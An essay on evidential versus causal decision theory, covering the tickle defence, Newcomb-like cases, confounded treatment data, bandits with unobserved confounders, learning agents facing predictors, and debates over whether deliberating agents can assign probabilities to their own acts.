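Huttegger's result removes Skyrms's trap, so an agent on the way to full self-knowledge need not get stuck before she reaches it. I would not read this as a proof that the tickle defence works, because it assumes that deliberation keeps uncovering the evidence in her act, which is close to what Eells needed to establish. Huttegger grants that deliberation sometimes won't do this. It can go in circles, and an agent may believe that the predictor knows more about how she decides than she can find out by introspection.

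The gap must fall below 0.001 for EDT to recommend taking both boxes, which is a demanding standard. If introspection removed 99% of an initial gap of 0.8, the remaining 0.008 would still be eight times that threshold, and EDT would still recommend taking one box.

### Lewis on partly rational agents

The philosopher David Lewis accepted in 1981 that the tickle defence succeeds for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. He objected that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Something besides their beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may be unable to tell how strong those beliefs and desires are until they act.

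The table of cravings shows that EDT can recommend refraining even if Susan is only slightly unsure whether she has the craving. Suppose she is 99% sure that she has it, and that an unrecognised lack of it would affect her choice as it affects other people's. Smoking would make her slightly surer of the craving, and refraining slightly less sure. Her probability for the lesion is then about 0.899 if she smokes and 0.847 if she refrains. That difference lowers the expected utility of smoking by about 51,000 units, while the pleasure of smoking adds at most 1,000, so EDT recommends refraining. It would recommend smoking only if she were more than 99.98% sure of her craving.

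Huttegger replies that every normative theory idealises. CDT requires an agent to weigh all the relevant causal relationships, which may also be beyond her. We should compare the theories' best versions to find out which is the better guide. Whether real people can follow them is a separate question. Huttegger also cites the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's point that it is hard to see how people act on beliefs they have no access to at all, and that this access may be as unconscious as the beliefs themselves.

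This reply is reasonable if the question is what an ideal agent should do, but it is less helpful for Susan. To use CDT, she has to know that smoking does not cause cancer, which she does in the story, whereas to use EDT she has to know the strength of her craving almost perfectly, and few smokers could claim to know that.

Huttegger makes a better point about what such ignorance implies about the agent. He says she acts with integrity if her choice depends only on her beliefs, her utilities and the decision rule she accepts. If her act is still evidence about the lesion after she has learned all she can about her attitudes, she must think that something else also influences her choice. A follower of CDT can be in the same position. She ignores the correlation and smokes, but she too believes that her reasons do not fully explain what she does, and Huttegger suggests that she may choose correctly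 for the wrong reasons.

That answers Lewis where the outside influence resembles a lapse, since Susan does not choose her lapses. It is less convincing where she acts on her own desires and merely misjudges their strength, because her reasons do produce the act even though she can't see them clearly.

### Robots that cannot observe their own desires

The robots in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* are an extreme case of this ignorance, because they have no beliefs about the utility functions they act on. They also cannot observe their own calculations, which blocks the tickle defence.

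EDT agents can smoke in large numbers, and for a reason rather than by accident, while their acts remain evidence of their type. When the two types are equally common, the correlation might look like a by-product of accidents, because smoke-lovers that follow EDT smoke only slightly more often than they would by accident. But a commenter calculated what happens when more than 90% of the robots are smoke-lovers. If the proportion is 95%, about 53% of the smoke-lovers smoke, which is half of all the robots. Practically every robot that smokes is then a smoke-lover, compared with 90% of those that refrain, and both acts are worth −90 to a smoke-lover.

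Choosing a policy in advance does not help. An "updateless" agent settles its policy as soon as it exists, before it has observed anything. According to the post, reasoning from a position of greater ignorance would not help the robots, because their problem is a lack of self-knowledge.

A reply below the post suggests how easily the example could fail. It replaces the cigarettes with an enchanted sword that rewards good people and torments evil ones, and the person considering it does not know which she is. A human in her position might feel a warm glow at the thought of wielding the sword safely and infer that she is good. This glow is a tickle produced by the calculation itself. The robots never feel one because their designer has cut the connection that would produce it.

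Another commenter tried to find a case that does not depend on bad design. An agent can do nothing, for a payoff of 0, or attempt a mission that has even odds of success and is worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. It can first run a computation that subtracts 10 from its payoff and moves its probability of success to either 1% or 99%. Running the computation is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000) − 10 = 34.5, whereas attempting the mission without it is worth −450. The commenter feared that an EDT agent would skip the computation, reasoning that if it attempts the mission, it must have computed a 99% chance of success.

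A reply pointed out that EDT conditions on everything the agent knows, including that it has not run the computation. The commenter then agreed that the example had confused two ways of separating the act from the computation. They still held that EDT and CDT recommend different acts only if the agent cannot observe its internal states just before it chooses, or if the causal graph is unusual. The exchange supports the modest conclusion that following a fixed procedure, as the robots do, is not enough to protect an EDT agent, which must also know the procedure's inputs.

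### A case that does not depend on hidden desires

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, offer a counterexample in which the agent's motives are clear. They want to support Lewis's charge that EDT recommends "managing the news". They think Newcomb's problem is a poor example for this purpose, because FDT also recommends taking one box, but for other reasons.

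In their case, captors toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds in a cell. In each round a light is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads; otherwise it is green. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later light is red too. His captors erase his memory between rounds, so he does not know which round he is in. He is certain he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

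Paying cannot change the coin. But if John pays whenever he sees red, he will see red more often, and each red light will be a weaker sign of tails. Imagine 2,000 prisoners like him, with the coin landing tails for half of them:

| What they do on seeing red | Red lights after tails | Red lights after heads | Share after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1,890 | 290 | 0.867 |
| Don't pay | 1,800 | 200 | 0.900 |

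EDT therefore recommends that John pay, because paying lowers his probability of torture from 0.9 to about 0.867. CDT and FDT recommend that he keep his dollar. The captors torture payers as often as non-payers, so a defender of EDT cannot reply that its followers do better, as one can in Newcomb's problem. Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to someone with migraines who pays a forecasting company to send extra false alarms. EDT would not recommend paying for future false alarms, but learning that one had already paid for them would be good news. John pays now because doing so is evidence that he paid before.

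Some philosophers hold that John should treat the red light only as news that he sees red at some point. On that view, his probability of torture is about 0.84 whether he pays or not. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore add a second coin, which decides whether the bright or the dim light comes first. John then never has the same experience twice, so the figures of 0.867 and 0.9 hold on this view as well.

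They say that the tickle defence plainly does not apply to the case, because what matters is John's actual choice and not any urge behind it. This is right for John as they describe him. Knowing all his beliefs and desires does not screen off the connection between his choices, because he is still certain that they match. If he supposes that he pays, he must conclude that he also paid in the other round if he saw red there, and likewise if he supposes that he refuses.

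The answer is less clear if John is only nearly certain, although Isaacs and Levinstein say the case still works. Suppose his choices match because the same beliefs and desires produce them, apart from an occasional slip. Once he knows that his motives lead him to pay, he can infer that he probably paid in the other round too. A refusal now would look like a slip and give him no evidence about that round. His motives would then screen off his act as Susan's craving does, and EDT would have no reason to spend the dollar. But he has to deliberate to find out where his motives lead, and until he finishes, his choice is still evidence about the other round. Isaacs and Levinstein make a similar concession in a footnote, where they say that EDT's verdict would plausibly change under a ratifiability requirement. Roughly, this requires that a choice still look best to someone who is sure of making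 it. They doubt such requirements because these sometimes forbid every available act.

John's case is harder for EDT than Susan's because his input model is accurate. The correlation holds between two uses of his own decision procedure and is not taken from people who choose differently, so describing that procedure more carefully would not remove it. Choosing earlier would help, because before John sees any light, his probability of torture is 0.5 whether he plans to pay or not. An EDT agent who could commit himself at that point would keep his money.

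## The doctor, the gambler and the learner

John's evidence came from his own choice in the other round. Most people facing a decision have only records of what others did, and those others may have had different reasons for their choices. The standard example is medicine, where doctors do not prescribe at random.

### The doctor who reads other doctors' records

In a long online argument, a critic of EDT described a doctor deciding whether to prescribe HAART, a combination of antiretroviral drugs, for HIV. Patients who receive HAART die more often than patients who don't, because doctors give it to people who are already very sick, and the records leave out how sick each patient was. The critic argued that a doctor who follows EDT and conditions on prescribing the drugs will decide to withhold a treatment that saves lives.

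Some invented figures for 1,000 patients show how this can happen:

| | Treated | Died | Untreated | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Mildly ill | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All patients | 500 | 165 (33%) | 500 | 100 (20%) |

The drugs lower the death rate in both groups, but a doctor who has only the bottom row will find that treated patients did worse. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a starker case. In its model clinic, physicians give one treatment to the oldest fifth of patients, who would not recover on either, and a second treatment to everyone else. When the model's one free parameter is 0.1, nobody on the first treatment recovers, while 37.5% of those on the second do. Yet the first would cure 40% of patients if everyone took it, and the second only 30%.

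Defenders of EDT replied that the critic had picked the wrong reference class. The 33% and 20% describe patients whose doctors could see how ill they were. Suppose that Ruth, who follows EDT, must decide about a patient she has never met, and that the file does not mention severity. Her choice cannot depend on something she cannot see, so the probability of severe illness is 0.5 whether she treats or not. The patient's risk of death is then:

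- Treat: 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.225.
- Don't treat: 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.35.

Ruth conditions on her act, as EDT requires, and prescribes the drugs. If she knew that the patient was severely ill, she would condition on that too and compare 40% with 60%. One defender expected the probability of death given that an EDT agent prescribes the drugs to roughly equal the probability of death under an intervention. The defender would have counted a larger difference between the two against EDT.

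The critic answered that anyone who handles the hidden factor properly has stopped using EDT, because EDT is based on expected deaths given HAART. This objection confuses a probability with a frequency in a data set. Under EDT, Ruth should use her own conditional probabilities, given everything she knows, including that the earlier doctors could see something she can't. She therefore doesn't have to use their 33%.

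The critic had a stronger point in asking where Ruth gets her numbers. Her calculation uses the four death rates for severe and mild illness, which the records don't contain. Telling her to observe severity doesn't help, because people who analyse real data often can't observe the factor they need. Statisticians have spent a century developing methods for doing without it.

Even a complete table would not show whether to prescribe the drugs, because that also depends on what caused what. Suppose the row labelled "severely ill" actually counts patients who developed organ damage some weeks after the prescription, and that the drugs often cause such damage. The numbers in the table stay the same, but treating a patient now raises the chance of damage from 0.2 to 0.8. The risk of death is then 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.33 with the drugs and 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.20 without them, so the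 same thousand records that supported treatment when the illness came before the prescription now count against it.

Another participant thought that the reference-class defence proves too much. If all our data about falling off cliffs came from drunk people, the defence would let a sober EDT agent ignore the data because those people chose differently, even though the fall kills people however they came to fall. To know which correlations still hold when someone different is choosing, and why, the agent needs causal knowledge, which neither EDT's formula nor a table of frequencies supplies.

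So EDT does not commit Ruth to withholding the drugs, but the advice to "look at people like yourself" is useless until she knows why the earlier patients got the treatment they did. She can condition on her beliefs about causes, as on any others, without adopting CDT's rule for ranking acts. Causal inference is not exclusive to CDT. The statistician Philip Dawid has based a framework for it on statistical decision theory, and Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, finds that framework compatible in many respects with his own causal graphs.

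A randomised trial would give Ruth the death rates she needs. If patients get the drugs on a coin flip, the treated and untreated groups contain about the same share of severely ill patients. About 22.5% of the treated patients and about 35% of the untreated die, and nobody has to record severity to find this out. Ruth's choice is as unrelated to severity as the coin flip, so the trial's patients are the right reference class for her.

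### The gambler with an inclination

The comparison with a coin no longer holds once Ruth meets the patient. She may pick up signs of severe illness that she couldn't name, and if so, her leaning towards treatment is evidence about the patient.

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, built an example in which this kind of evidence is worth a great deal. A casino has two new slot machines. It has discovered that two factors together predict which machine a customer will go for: whether the customer is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking. The customers don't know this about themselves. The machines can sense both factors, and the casino sets the chance of winning accordingly:

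| Customer and lights | Inclined to play | Machine 1 wins | Machine 2 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, not blinking | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, blinking | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk, not blinking | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk, blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

The four situations are equally likely. Customers who follow their inclination win 10%, 10%, 20% and 20% of the time in them, or 15% on average. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%, so state inspectors recruit customers and send each to a machine at random. Each machine then pays out 30% of the time, and the casino passes the inspection. A customer who always played the machine she was not inclined to play would win 50%, 50%, 40% and 40% of the time, or 45% on average.

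The two obvious sources of data would not lead her to this strategy, because both make the machines look equally good. Someone watching the casino floor finds that players win 15% of the time on either machine, and the inspectors find that they win 30% of the time on either. But if she notices that she is about to play machine 1, she is either sober in front of steady lights or drunk in front of blinking ones, with equal probability. She doesn't need to know which. Averaged over the two cases, her chance of winning is 15% on machine 1 and 45% on machine 2.

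She could work out the 45% without seeing the casino's table, but she would need both observations from the casino floor and the inspectors' data. Everyone on the floor follows their inclination, so observation alone can't provide the figure. Half of the people whom the inspectors sent to machine 2 were going to play it anyway, and they won 15% of the time. If q is the winning rate for the other half, then 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5q = 0.30, so q = 0.45.

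The algebra works for two machines but not generally for more. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl therefore propose an experiment that interrupts each player just before she acts, records the machine she was about to play, and then assigns her a machine at random. Their rule for using the results, the regret decision criterion, is to choose the act a that maximises E[Y_a | X = x], where x is the player's inclination and Y_a is what she would win by doing a.

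In a second version of the casino, machine 1 looks better in the observational data but worse in the randomised trial. Customers who choose for themselves win 40% of the time on machine 1 and 15% on machine 2, while those assigned at random win 35% of the time on machine 1 and 37.5% on machine 2. According to the payout table, the best strategy is again to switch away from whichever machine the player is inclined towards, which wins 45% of the time.

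Bareinboim and colleagues simulated 1,000 plays in the first casino and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. They used Thompson sampling, a standard learning method that plays each machine about as often as it seems likely to be the best. A version that ignored the player's inclination fell short of the best possible winnings by about 150 wins, roughly the same shortfall as choosing by coin flip. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this regret as linear, meaning that the losses keep growing at the same rate however long the learner plays. A version that treated the inclination as one more observation fell short by 11 wins. Their own version, which also started with the observational data and a weighting based on the regret criterion, fell short by about 1. Most of the improvement came from adding the inclination, and the causal refinements accounted for the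 last 10 wins.

Like Susan's craving, the gambler's inclination screens off her act from the hidden factors, so EDT and CDT agree once she knows it. But smoking was the better act for Susan whether or not she had the craving, whereas which machine is better for the gambler depends on her inclination. A randomised trial averages over all players. The gambler doesn't need that average, because she is still drunk or sober when she sits down, and her inclination is evidence about which machine will pay.

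All this requires the inclination to be distinct from the act. Pearl (2013), in *The Curse of Free-Will and the Paradox of Inevitable Regret*, describes a puzzle that arises if we treat them as the same. The data show that students who chose school A would have done better at school B, and that students who chose B would have done better at A. A student about to choose A reads this and switches to B. She now seems to belong with the students who chose B, so she should switch back, and she is tempted to toss a coin.

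In the casino, tossing a coin would give her 30% when she could have had 45%. Her mistake is to update on the switch as if it were a fresh inclination. The students who chose B leaned towards B before they had seen any data, but she leaned towards A, and that first leaning still indicates the same thing after she changes her mind.

The figures do depend on how she came by that inclination, though. The 45% holds for inclinations formed the way the casino's ordinary customers form theirs. If she walks up to the machines already planning to do the opposite of whatever she feels like doing, the plan may influence what she feels like doing, and the 45% may not apply to her. So the question of the reference class arises again, this time for inclinations.

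### Measuring what an inclination is worth

Researchers had generally assumed that nobody could sample directly from a distribution like the one behind the 45%, since it concerns what would happen if people who were going to do one thing did another. In *Counterfactual Realizability* (2025), Raghavan and Bareinboim take the casino experiment as proof that an agent sometimes can, and work out which other counterfactual distributions can be sampled in physical experiments. They prove that, in the settings that motivate their work, a strategy using such data outperforms one based on observation or on intervention alone. In a follow-up, *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (2026), they examine what further quantities a researcher can calculate once such data are available.

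In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) generalise the idea with "counterfactual policies", which take the agent's intended act as an input along with whatever else it has observed. The trials that support these policies have to take account of the intention before randomising. They also discuss a trade-off between getting the best results and preserving the agent's autonomy.

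That trade-off matters when the decision-maker is a patient rather than a gambler. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) accepts the reasoning in the casino example but objects that overruling a patient's or doctor's decision is often impossible or unethical. It proposes using records of who took their assigned treatment, which partly reveal the same hidden factors. Park and Lee also take care to state which experimental abilities their method assumes, because a counterfactual that can be defined mathematically may be impossible to measure.

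Ruth could use such an experiment herself. If a trial recorded what each doctor meant to prescribe before the coin was tossed, she could find out how good her hunches are, though she would have to assume that they resemble those of the doctors in the trial.

### The learner whose environment predicts it

A gambler who plays for long enough can estimate the payouts from her own past play and stop relying on other people's results. Every act in her data then came from her own decision procedure, so it seems clear whose choices the data describe.

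It doesn't settle everything, because the casino designed its machines around its customers' habits. If customers learned to go against their inclinations, the casino could study the new habit and reverse the payouts. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, examine learners in this position. In one of their examples, an experimenter has a self-driving car drive carefully on randomly chosen days, and may find that careful driving is safer and takes little extra time. But other drivers don't know which days those are. If the cars always drive carefully, other drivers learn to cut in front of them, which makes careful driving slower and less safe than the experiment suggested.

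In their model, rewards can depend on the learner's policy, which is the set of probabilities with which it takes each act, as well as on the act itself. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the policy but not the outcome of any random choice the learner makes. If the learner takes one box with probability p, taking one box earns 10p on average and taking both earns 5 + 10p.

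| Probability of one-boxing | One box earns | Both boxes earn | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is always to take one box. A value-based learner keeps a running estimate of the reward from each act, usually takes the act with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another. Suppose it starts by taking one box 90% of the time. It earns about 9 when it takes one box and about 14 when it takes both, so it starts taking both more often. The predictor responds by filling the opaque box less often, and both estimates fall. But taking both always earns 5 more than taking one, so the learner keeps moving towards it. It ends up with correct estimates but earns only 5, when it could have earned 10 by always taking one box.

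Bell and colleagues prove a general result that covers this example. Suppose a learner eventually takes the act with the highest estimated value almost all the time, and its estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. Then it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, which is one whose acts are all optimal for a learner that follows it. In their Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. The one exception is that a learner that stops exploring may never find out what two boxes would have earned, and so can settle on one box.

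The learner arrives at CDT's answer without a causal graph because its exploration, like the inspectors' coin, varies the act while the predictor's information stays the same. The data therefore accurately show what happens when the learner departs from its policy on one occasion, but not what a different policy would earn.

If the predictor instead foresaw the act itself, including any exploratory act, then with the original prizes and 99% accuracy the learner's average rewards would match EDT's calculations, and it would come to prefer one box. Bell and colleagues note that most versions of Newcomb's problem have this kind of predictor, and that an ordinary model, in which rewards depend only on the act, can represent them. So what an agent learns about Newcomb's problem from its own track record depends on whether the predictor can foresee its random choices.

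Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, Death has predicted whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will wait in the predicted city. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to choose each city with probability one half. A learner that always gives most of the probability to the act with the highest estimate can't follow this policy, so it never converges. Learners that shift their probabilities more gradually often do converge in cases like this. In a variant where the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, simulated learners reliably reached it as long as they reduced their exploration slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also prove that every problem in which rewards vary continuously with the policy has a ratifiable policy, but they construct a three-act problem with only one such policy, and even the gradual learners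 almost surely fail to converge to it.

These results concern learners that attach values to single acts. According to Bell and colleagues, earlier work on learning in such problems usually had the learner attach values to whole policies, and typically found that the learner converges to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. In the Newcomb table, a learner that values whole policies would compare the figures in the last column and take one box. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers a broader class of problems, where the environment contains a copy of the learner and can run it on histories that never happened. The paper also treats one-boxing as plainly the optimal strategy when Newcomb's problem takes this form.

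A defender of CDT can accept all this and say that the act-valuing learner did nothing wrong, because on every occasion the two boxes together held more than one box alone. But that learner compares its acts as if its policy were fixed, when each comparison changes the policy and the predictor observes the policy. If the policy is what the agent controls, it should maximise the last column.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that chooses among policies directly. Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory for agents whose models may all be wrong. When the agent has no basis for assigning probabilities to rival models, it keeps them all and picks the policy with the best worst-case expected result. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing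 and the transparent box holds $1. If the predictor has accuracy α and the agent takes one box with probability p, the predictor predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). Raising p from 0 to 1 therefore adds $10(2α − 1) to the expected contents of the opaque box but gives up the $1 in the transparent box, so one-boxing is better whenever α is above 0.55. The simulated agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it.

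Aryal and colleagues present this as the right choice made for the right reason, and say that EDT takes one box while misrepresenting the causal structure. The test supports a weaker claim, because the agent starts with the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way the prediction depends on its policy. They acknowledge that it has nothing left to learn. The worst-case reasoning also appears to contribute nothing, since the agent has no rival models to choose between. Any agent that computed the average reward of each policy from the same information would make the same choices. In the experiment where their agent does learn, the environment contains no predictor.

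A learner without that information would have to try out whole policies, keeping to each one long enough for the predictor to notice. Bell and colleagues mention recent methods that learn to estimate expected reward as a function of the policy. In principle, these methods avoid the problem their own learners have, though it is not yet clear how practical they are.

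## A bet on your own choice

The learner in Newcomb's problem took one box with some probability p, and the predictor knew p. An onlooker can also assign a probability to someone else's act. It is less clear that a person can assign one to her own act while she is still deciding. Yet a model that correlates acts with states usually implies such a probability, as Nora's survey figures did.

The philosopher Isaac Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz distinguishes two versions of this thesis in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002). On the weak version, a deliberating agent gives none of her options a probability of zero or one. On the strong version, she gives them no probabilities at all. The strong version seems to be a problem for EDT, because the usual definition of P(S | A) divides by P(A).

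### What the price of a ticket measures

Suppose a ticket pays 200 if it rains, and someone is equally willing to buy or sell it for 90. Her betting rate for rain is 90/200 = 0.45, and on a long-standing view that is also her probability for rain. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that this way of measuring probability fails when the ticket concerns the buyer's own choice.

Tess can spend the afternoon walking (act A), which is worth 10 to her, or swimming (act B), which is worth 8. She is offered a ticket that pays 3 if she swims. If she buys it at price c and swims, she ends up with 8 + 3 − c = 11 − c. If she doesn't buy it and walks, she has 10. So she buys the ticket at any price below 1, and then swims. She would do this whether she had previously thought a swim likely or very unlikely, so the price she will pay does not measure her belief that she will swim.

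Tickets with other payoffs make this plainer:

| Ticket pays, if she swims | Price below which she buys | That price divided by the payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 28 | 0.93 |

Tess's betting rate climbs towards 1 as the payoff grows, although a betting rate is supposed to stay the same when the payoff changes. Only the net gain matters to her, so she buys whenever the payoff exceeds the price by more than 2, which is what she loses by swimming instead of walking.

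Levi applied a similar argument to the better act. Suppose the ticket pays 3 if Tess *walks*. She has four options, since she can buy the ticket or not and walk or swim. Buying the ticket and walking is worth 13 − c, and walking without it is worth 10, so she should be willing to pay up to 3 for it. Her betting rate for walking is therefore 1. If that is also her probability, she is certain that she will walk.

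Levi holds that an act is not an option for an agent who is certain she won't do it. It follows that Tess never had the option of swimming. The same reasoning applies whenever one act is better than another, so the principles of rational choice would never rule out anything the agent could have done. To avoid that result, Levi gives up the act probabilities.

### Probabilities with no work to do

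Spohn's other argument does not involve bets. Suppose a walk is worth 10 to Tess and a swim 8, whether she thinks she has a 10% or a 90% chance of swimming. She picks the walk because she values it more. Her probability of swimming plays no part in the comparison, so Spohn saw no reason for a theory of choice to include such probabilities.

Rabinowicz describes Spohn and Levi as trying to show that act probabilities are incoherent. Levi (2007) replies in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that neither of them claimed this. He argues that Tess can coherently have a probability for swimming while she deliberates, but that it is a "useless epiphenomenon". She should not use one number both as her degree of belief that she will swim and as the betting rate for calculating expected utilities. Even doing that would not make her inconsistent, but she would have to accept that her principles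 of choice never exclude an available act. Levi adds that his argument always assumed that probabilities and betting rates coincide, although he had not said so in earlier versions.

The thesis therefore claims less than its slogan suggests. It only restricts which numbers may enter the calculation, so Tess can still have opinions about herself that she doesn't use there.

### Replies to the two arguments

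Rabinowicz denies that probabilities must match betting rates. Before anyone mentions a ticket, Tess thinks she will probably walk. The offer gives her a reason to swim, and so changes how likely she is to swim. Her betting rate is therefore a poor guide to the probability she assigned to swimming before the offer, but that doesn't show that she assigned none.

He also questions Levi's use of the four options. Tess may be happy to buy-and-walk without being happy to buy the ticket considered on its own. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may want to swerve and accelerate, but he won't want to accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Levi replies that Tess chooses the whole combination, so such doubts do not arise. If she could only accept or refuse the ticket, and could not control whether she walked, Levi would accept that she could have a probability for walking, because she would no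 longer be deliberating about it. This is a fair answer to the motorist example, but it does not answer Rabinowicz's first objection, since the price Tess would pay when she has four options need not reflect what she believed when she had two.

Rabinowicz then describes a bet that might do better. Tess agrees to trade the swimming ticket at a fixed price without knowing whether she will have to buy it or sell it. Suppose she gives swimming a probability of 0.2, so that a ticket paying 3 is worth 0.60 to her. At a price of 0.60, she expects to break even whether she buys or sells. She would expect to lose 0.30 if she bought at 0.90 or sold at 0.30. If she judges the deal by its worse side, she accepts only at 0.60, which reveals her probability of 0.2. Because she doesn't know which side she will be on, the deal gives her no motive to swim or not to swim.

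Rabinowicz admits that people rarely know so little about what a deal will require of them. The result also depends on a disputed rule for choosing under uncertainty, and Tess would refuse under Levi's own rule. The result therefore suggests that act probabilities can have some connection with betting, but it doesn't provide a practical way to measure them.

In response to the claim that act probabilities are useless, Rabinowicz points out that Tess may have had good evidence yesterday that she would walk today. She still has that evidence when she starts to deliberate, so she needs a reason to discard the belief it supports. The belief may even help her deliberate, since she can spend less time on an option that looks both unattractive and unlikely. Act probabilities can also explain why some deliberation never settles. In Death in Damascus, the more the agent expects to go to one city,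 the more likely he thinks it is that Death is waiting there, which gives him a reason to choose the other. Spohn's response, which Rabinowicz quotes, is that a theory of how deliberation unfolds is different from decision theory.

Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, makes the stronger claim that deliberate action is impossible without beliefs about one's own decisions. As the walk comes to look better, Tess grows more confident that she will decide to walk, and her final decision consists partly in being sure of it. This belief is self-fulfilling, so she needs no earlier evidence for it. Joyce agrees with Spohn and Levi that the belief cannot justify the act. "I will probably walk, so I should walk" is a bad argument. In his view, act probabilities are part of the causal explanation of what Tess does.

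Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, rejects the usual arguments for the thesis and describes the problems it would create. If people lack probabilities for the options they are considering, their probabilities have gaps whenever they deliberate. Hájek thinks such gaps threaten the standard definition of conditional probability and the rule for updating on evidence. The gaps also extend to other propositions linked to the choice. In one of his examples, a man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no probability for going to Iraq, he can have none for her worrying either.

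### Knowing your own mind

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, regard these gaps as ordinary. Until lunch, Miss Marple was 75% confident that the butler did it. She has since found new evidence and is still thinking it over. A constable who reports that Miss Marple is 75% confident gives the wrong impression, because she has given up that opinion and not yet formed another. Deliberating about what to do also takes time, so Tess may likewise have no settled opinion about what she will do while she deliberates. This partly answers Hájek, but it makes the gap depend on how slowly people think.

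Liu and Price take their deeper argument from the philosopher Richard Moran. When someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look out of the window instead of inspecting your mind. You answer the question about your belief by answering the one about the weather. Liu and Price think the same holds for action. In their example, the owner of a bed and breakfast asks a guest whether he will have toast, and then whether he expects to order toast today. While the guest is still deciding, he can answer the second question only by answering the first. He will come to know what he is going to do by deciding, not by considering what he has ordered before.

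Liu and Price allow that the guest's phone could go on forecasting his order while he thinks. If we count the man and his phone as a single agent, we can say that this agent has an act probability. Liu and Price regard that as a choice of words, and in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019) they also treat much of the dispute between Joyce and Levi as verbal. Joyce counts a half-formed intention as a kind of belief and Levi does not, but both accept that a deliberating agent may set aside her evidence about what she is likely to do.

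This is a persuasive account of why Tess doesn't settle her afternoon by forecasting it, but it concerns the question "What will I do?" To apply EDT, Susan has to consider a conditional question, which is how likely the lesion would be if she smoked. She can do that while leaving it entirely open whether she will smoke.

Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* takes an intermediate position, that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't rule it out. The paper considers acts that are hard to carry out. One woman is thinking of running a marathon and has kept 30% of her past exercise resolutions. Another would certainly do the training but has to win her place in a lottery that gives her a 30% chance. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. The first woman would be wrong to regard her training as the second regards the lottery, because the training is up to her. She would also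 be wrong to ignore her record, which is evidence that the training will be hard and that she may need help.

Vavova sketches two ways of representing this without a probability gap. The first woman might be more confident of success than her record suggests, which would break the principle that confidence should match known chances. Or she might keep her confidence at 30% but hold it less firmly than the second woman does. Vavova doesn't work out either proposal in detail.

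The marathon does not contradict Spohn and Levi, though. Levi assumes that an agent is sure she will do whatever she chooses. By that standard, finishing months of training is not one of the first woman's present options, whereas resolving to start is. She can give a probability of 0.3 to keeping the resolution and none to making it. (The lapses in the smoking lesion case divide in the same way, since they come between what Susan decides and what she does.)

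### Control as a pattern in the probabilities

Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, a dissertation from the University of California, Irvine, starts instead with an agent who sees herself as part of nature. She has beliefs about her own acts just as she has beliefs about everything else, so she has act probabilities. Herrmann then has to explain how some events come to count as under the agent's control. Decision theorists usually stipulate the agent's options, but Herrmann tries to find them in the agent's attitudes.

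Under his proposal, "desirability tracking", an agent takes herself to control a set of alternatives if her probabilities for them follow their desirability as she learns more. In his example, the Titan Hyperion is wondering whether to fight Apollo. Fighting is the better option if Apollo comes alone, but not if his sister Artemis joins him. Hyperion can consult an infallible prophetess. If Hyperion controls whether he fights, his probability for fighting should go up if he supposes that she says Apollo is alone, and down if he supposes that she says Artemis is coming.

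Bets on one's own acts fit this account well, because an offer is another piece of information for the agent to learn. Suppose Tess thinks there is a 0.1 chance that someone will offer her the swimming ticket for 0.50. She is sure to swim if she gets the offer and sure to walk otherwise, so her probability for swimming is currently 0.1. The offer would raise it to 1. Her probability should change in this way if the choice is hers, but the change makes betting a bad way to measure it.

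On Herrmann's account, once Tess knows everything that bears on her choice, she has nothing left to be uncertain about and her deliberation is over. He accepts that this leaves room for deliberation but not for a moment of genuine choice. He also leaves open whether tracking is sufficient for control, since an agent's probabilities might show the pattern by accident.

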